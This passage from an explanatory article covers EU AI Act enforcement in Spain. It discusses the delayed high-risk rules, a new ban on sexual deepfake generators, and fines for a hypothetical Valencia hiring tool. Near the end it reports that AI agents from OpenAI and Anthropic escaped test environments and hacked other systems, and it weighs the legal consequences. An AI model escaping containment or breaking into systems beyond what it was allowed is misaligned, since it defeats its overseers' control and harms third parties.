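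BBVA, the Spanish bank, has a different criticism. It argues that the rush to agree left little room to settle what counts as an AI system or which systems are high-risk, so the delay gives companies more time without removing the uncertainty. This is a good objection to a delay without clarification, because companies that don't know whether the law covers them will be no better prepared in December 2027 unless somebody answers that question before then.

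The omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes, which are fake images that show real people naked or in sexual situations without their consent. The Spanish ministry says Spain proposed the ban, with French support, after users of Grok, the assistant on the social network X, produced nude images of women and minors. The ministry and DLA Piper's *Spain government approves the draft organic law* (2026) both count this as two new prohibited systems, presumably because images of children form a separate category.

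The ban covers selling such systems as well as using them, which matters because victims can seldom trace the person who made an image. It is easy to apply to an app made only to undress people in images, but harder to apply to a general image generator, whose developer can say it never intended this use. Supervisors will then have to judge whether the developer did enough to prevent it. In Spain, fines for breaking this ban also depend on the bill.

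### A Spanish hiring tool and an American model

Suppose a company in Valencia sells software that ranks job applicants. Under the bill, AESIA would be its main supervisor, but until 2 December 2027 the agency would have little to enforce beyond the AI Act's bans. The software would probably break the ban on emotion recognition at work, which the Commission's guidelines extend to recruitment, if it claimed to read applicants' emotions in video interviews, but not if it only ranked CVs.

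Other laws already apply. The AEPD can act if the company or its customers misuse applicants' personal data, and data protection law restricts fully automated decisions. Since 2021, Spanish employers that use algorithms affecting access to jobs have also had to tell works councils how those algorithms work. An applicant with a complaint today would do better to start with the AEPD than with AESIA.

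From December 2027, AESIA could ask the company to prove that it had met the high-risk duties. The Act caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. The limit for breaking the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3%, so this company could be fined up to €120,000. For a banned practice the limit is €35 million or 7%, so the fine could reach €280,000.

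Suppose the ranking software runs on a general-purpose model from a laboratory in the United States. AESIA would still supervise the software, but the European Commission's AI Office would supervise the model, as it does general-purpose models wherever their developers are based. If AESIA could not finish an investigation because it lacked information about the model, it could ask the AI Office to obtain that information. If the laboratory sold its own hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office could supervise the tool too.

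The model's developer has had legal duties since August 2025, or will have them from August 2027 if the model predates August 2025. For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties with fines. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A laboratory with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

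The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters (December 2026), citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

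Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to such tests because it excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Legislators had a sensible reason for this exclusion, since a laboratory has to be able to study a dangerous ability before it can guard against it. However, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its use. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test in which an agent breaks into another company's computers.

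The strength of the exclusion as a defence may depend on which model the agents were running on. It is weak if the model was already on sale in the EU, but the lawyers have a better case if it was unreleased. The Commission might then be able to fine a laboratory for poor paperwork on a released model, but not for letting an unreleased one escape from a test.
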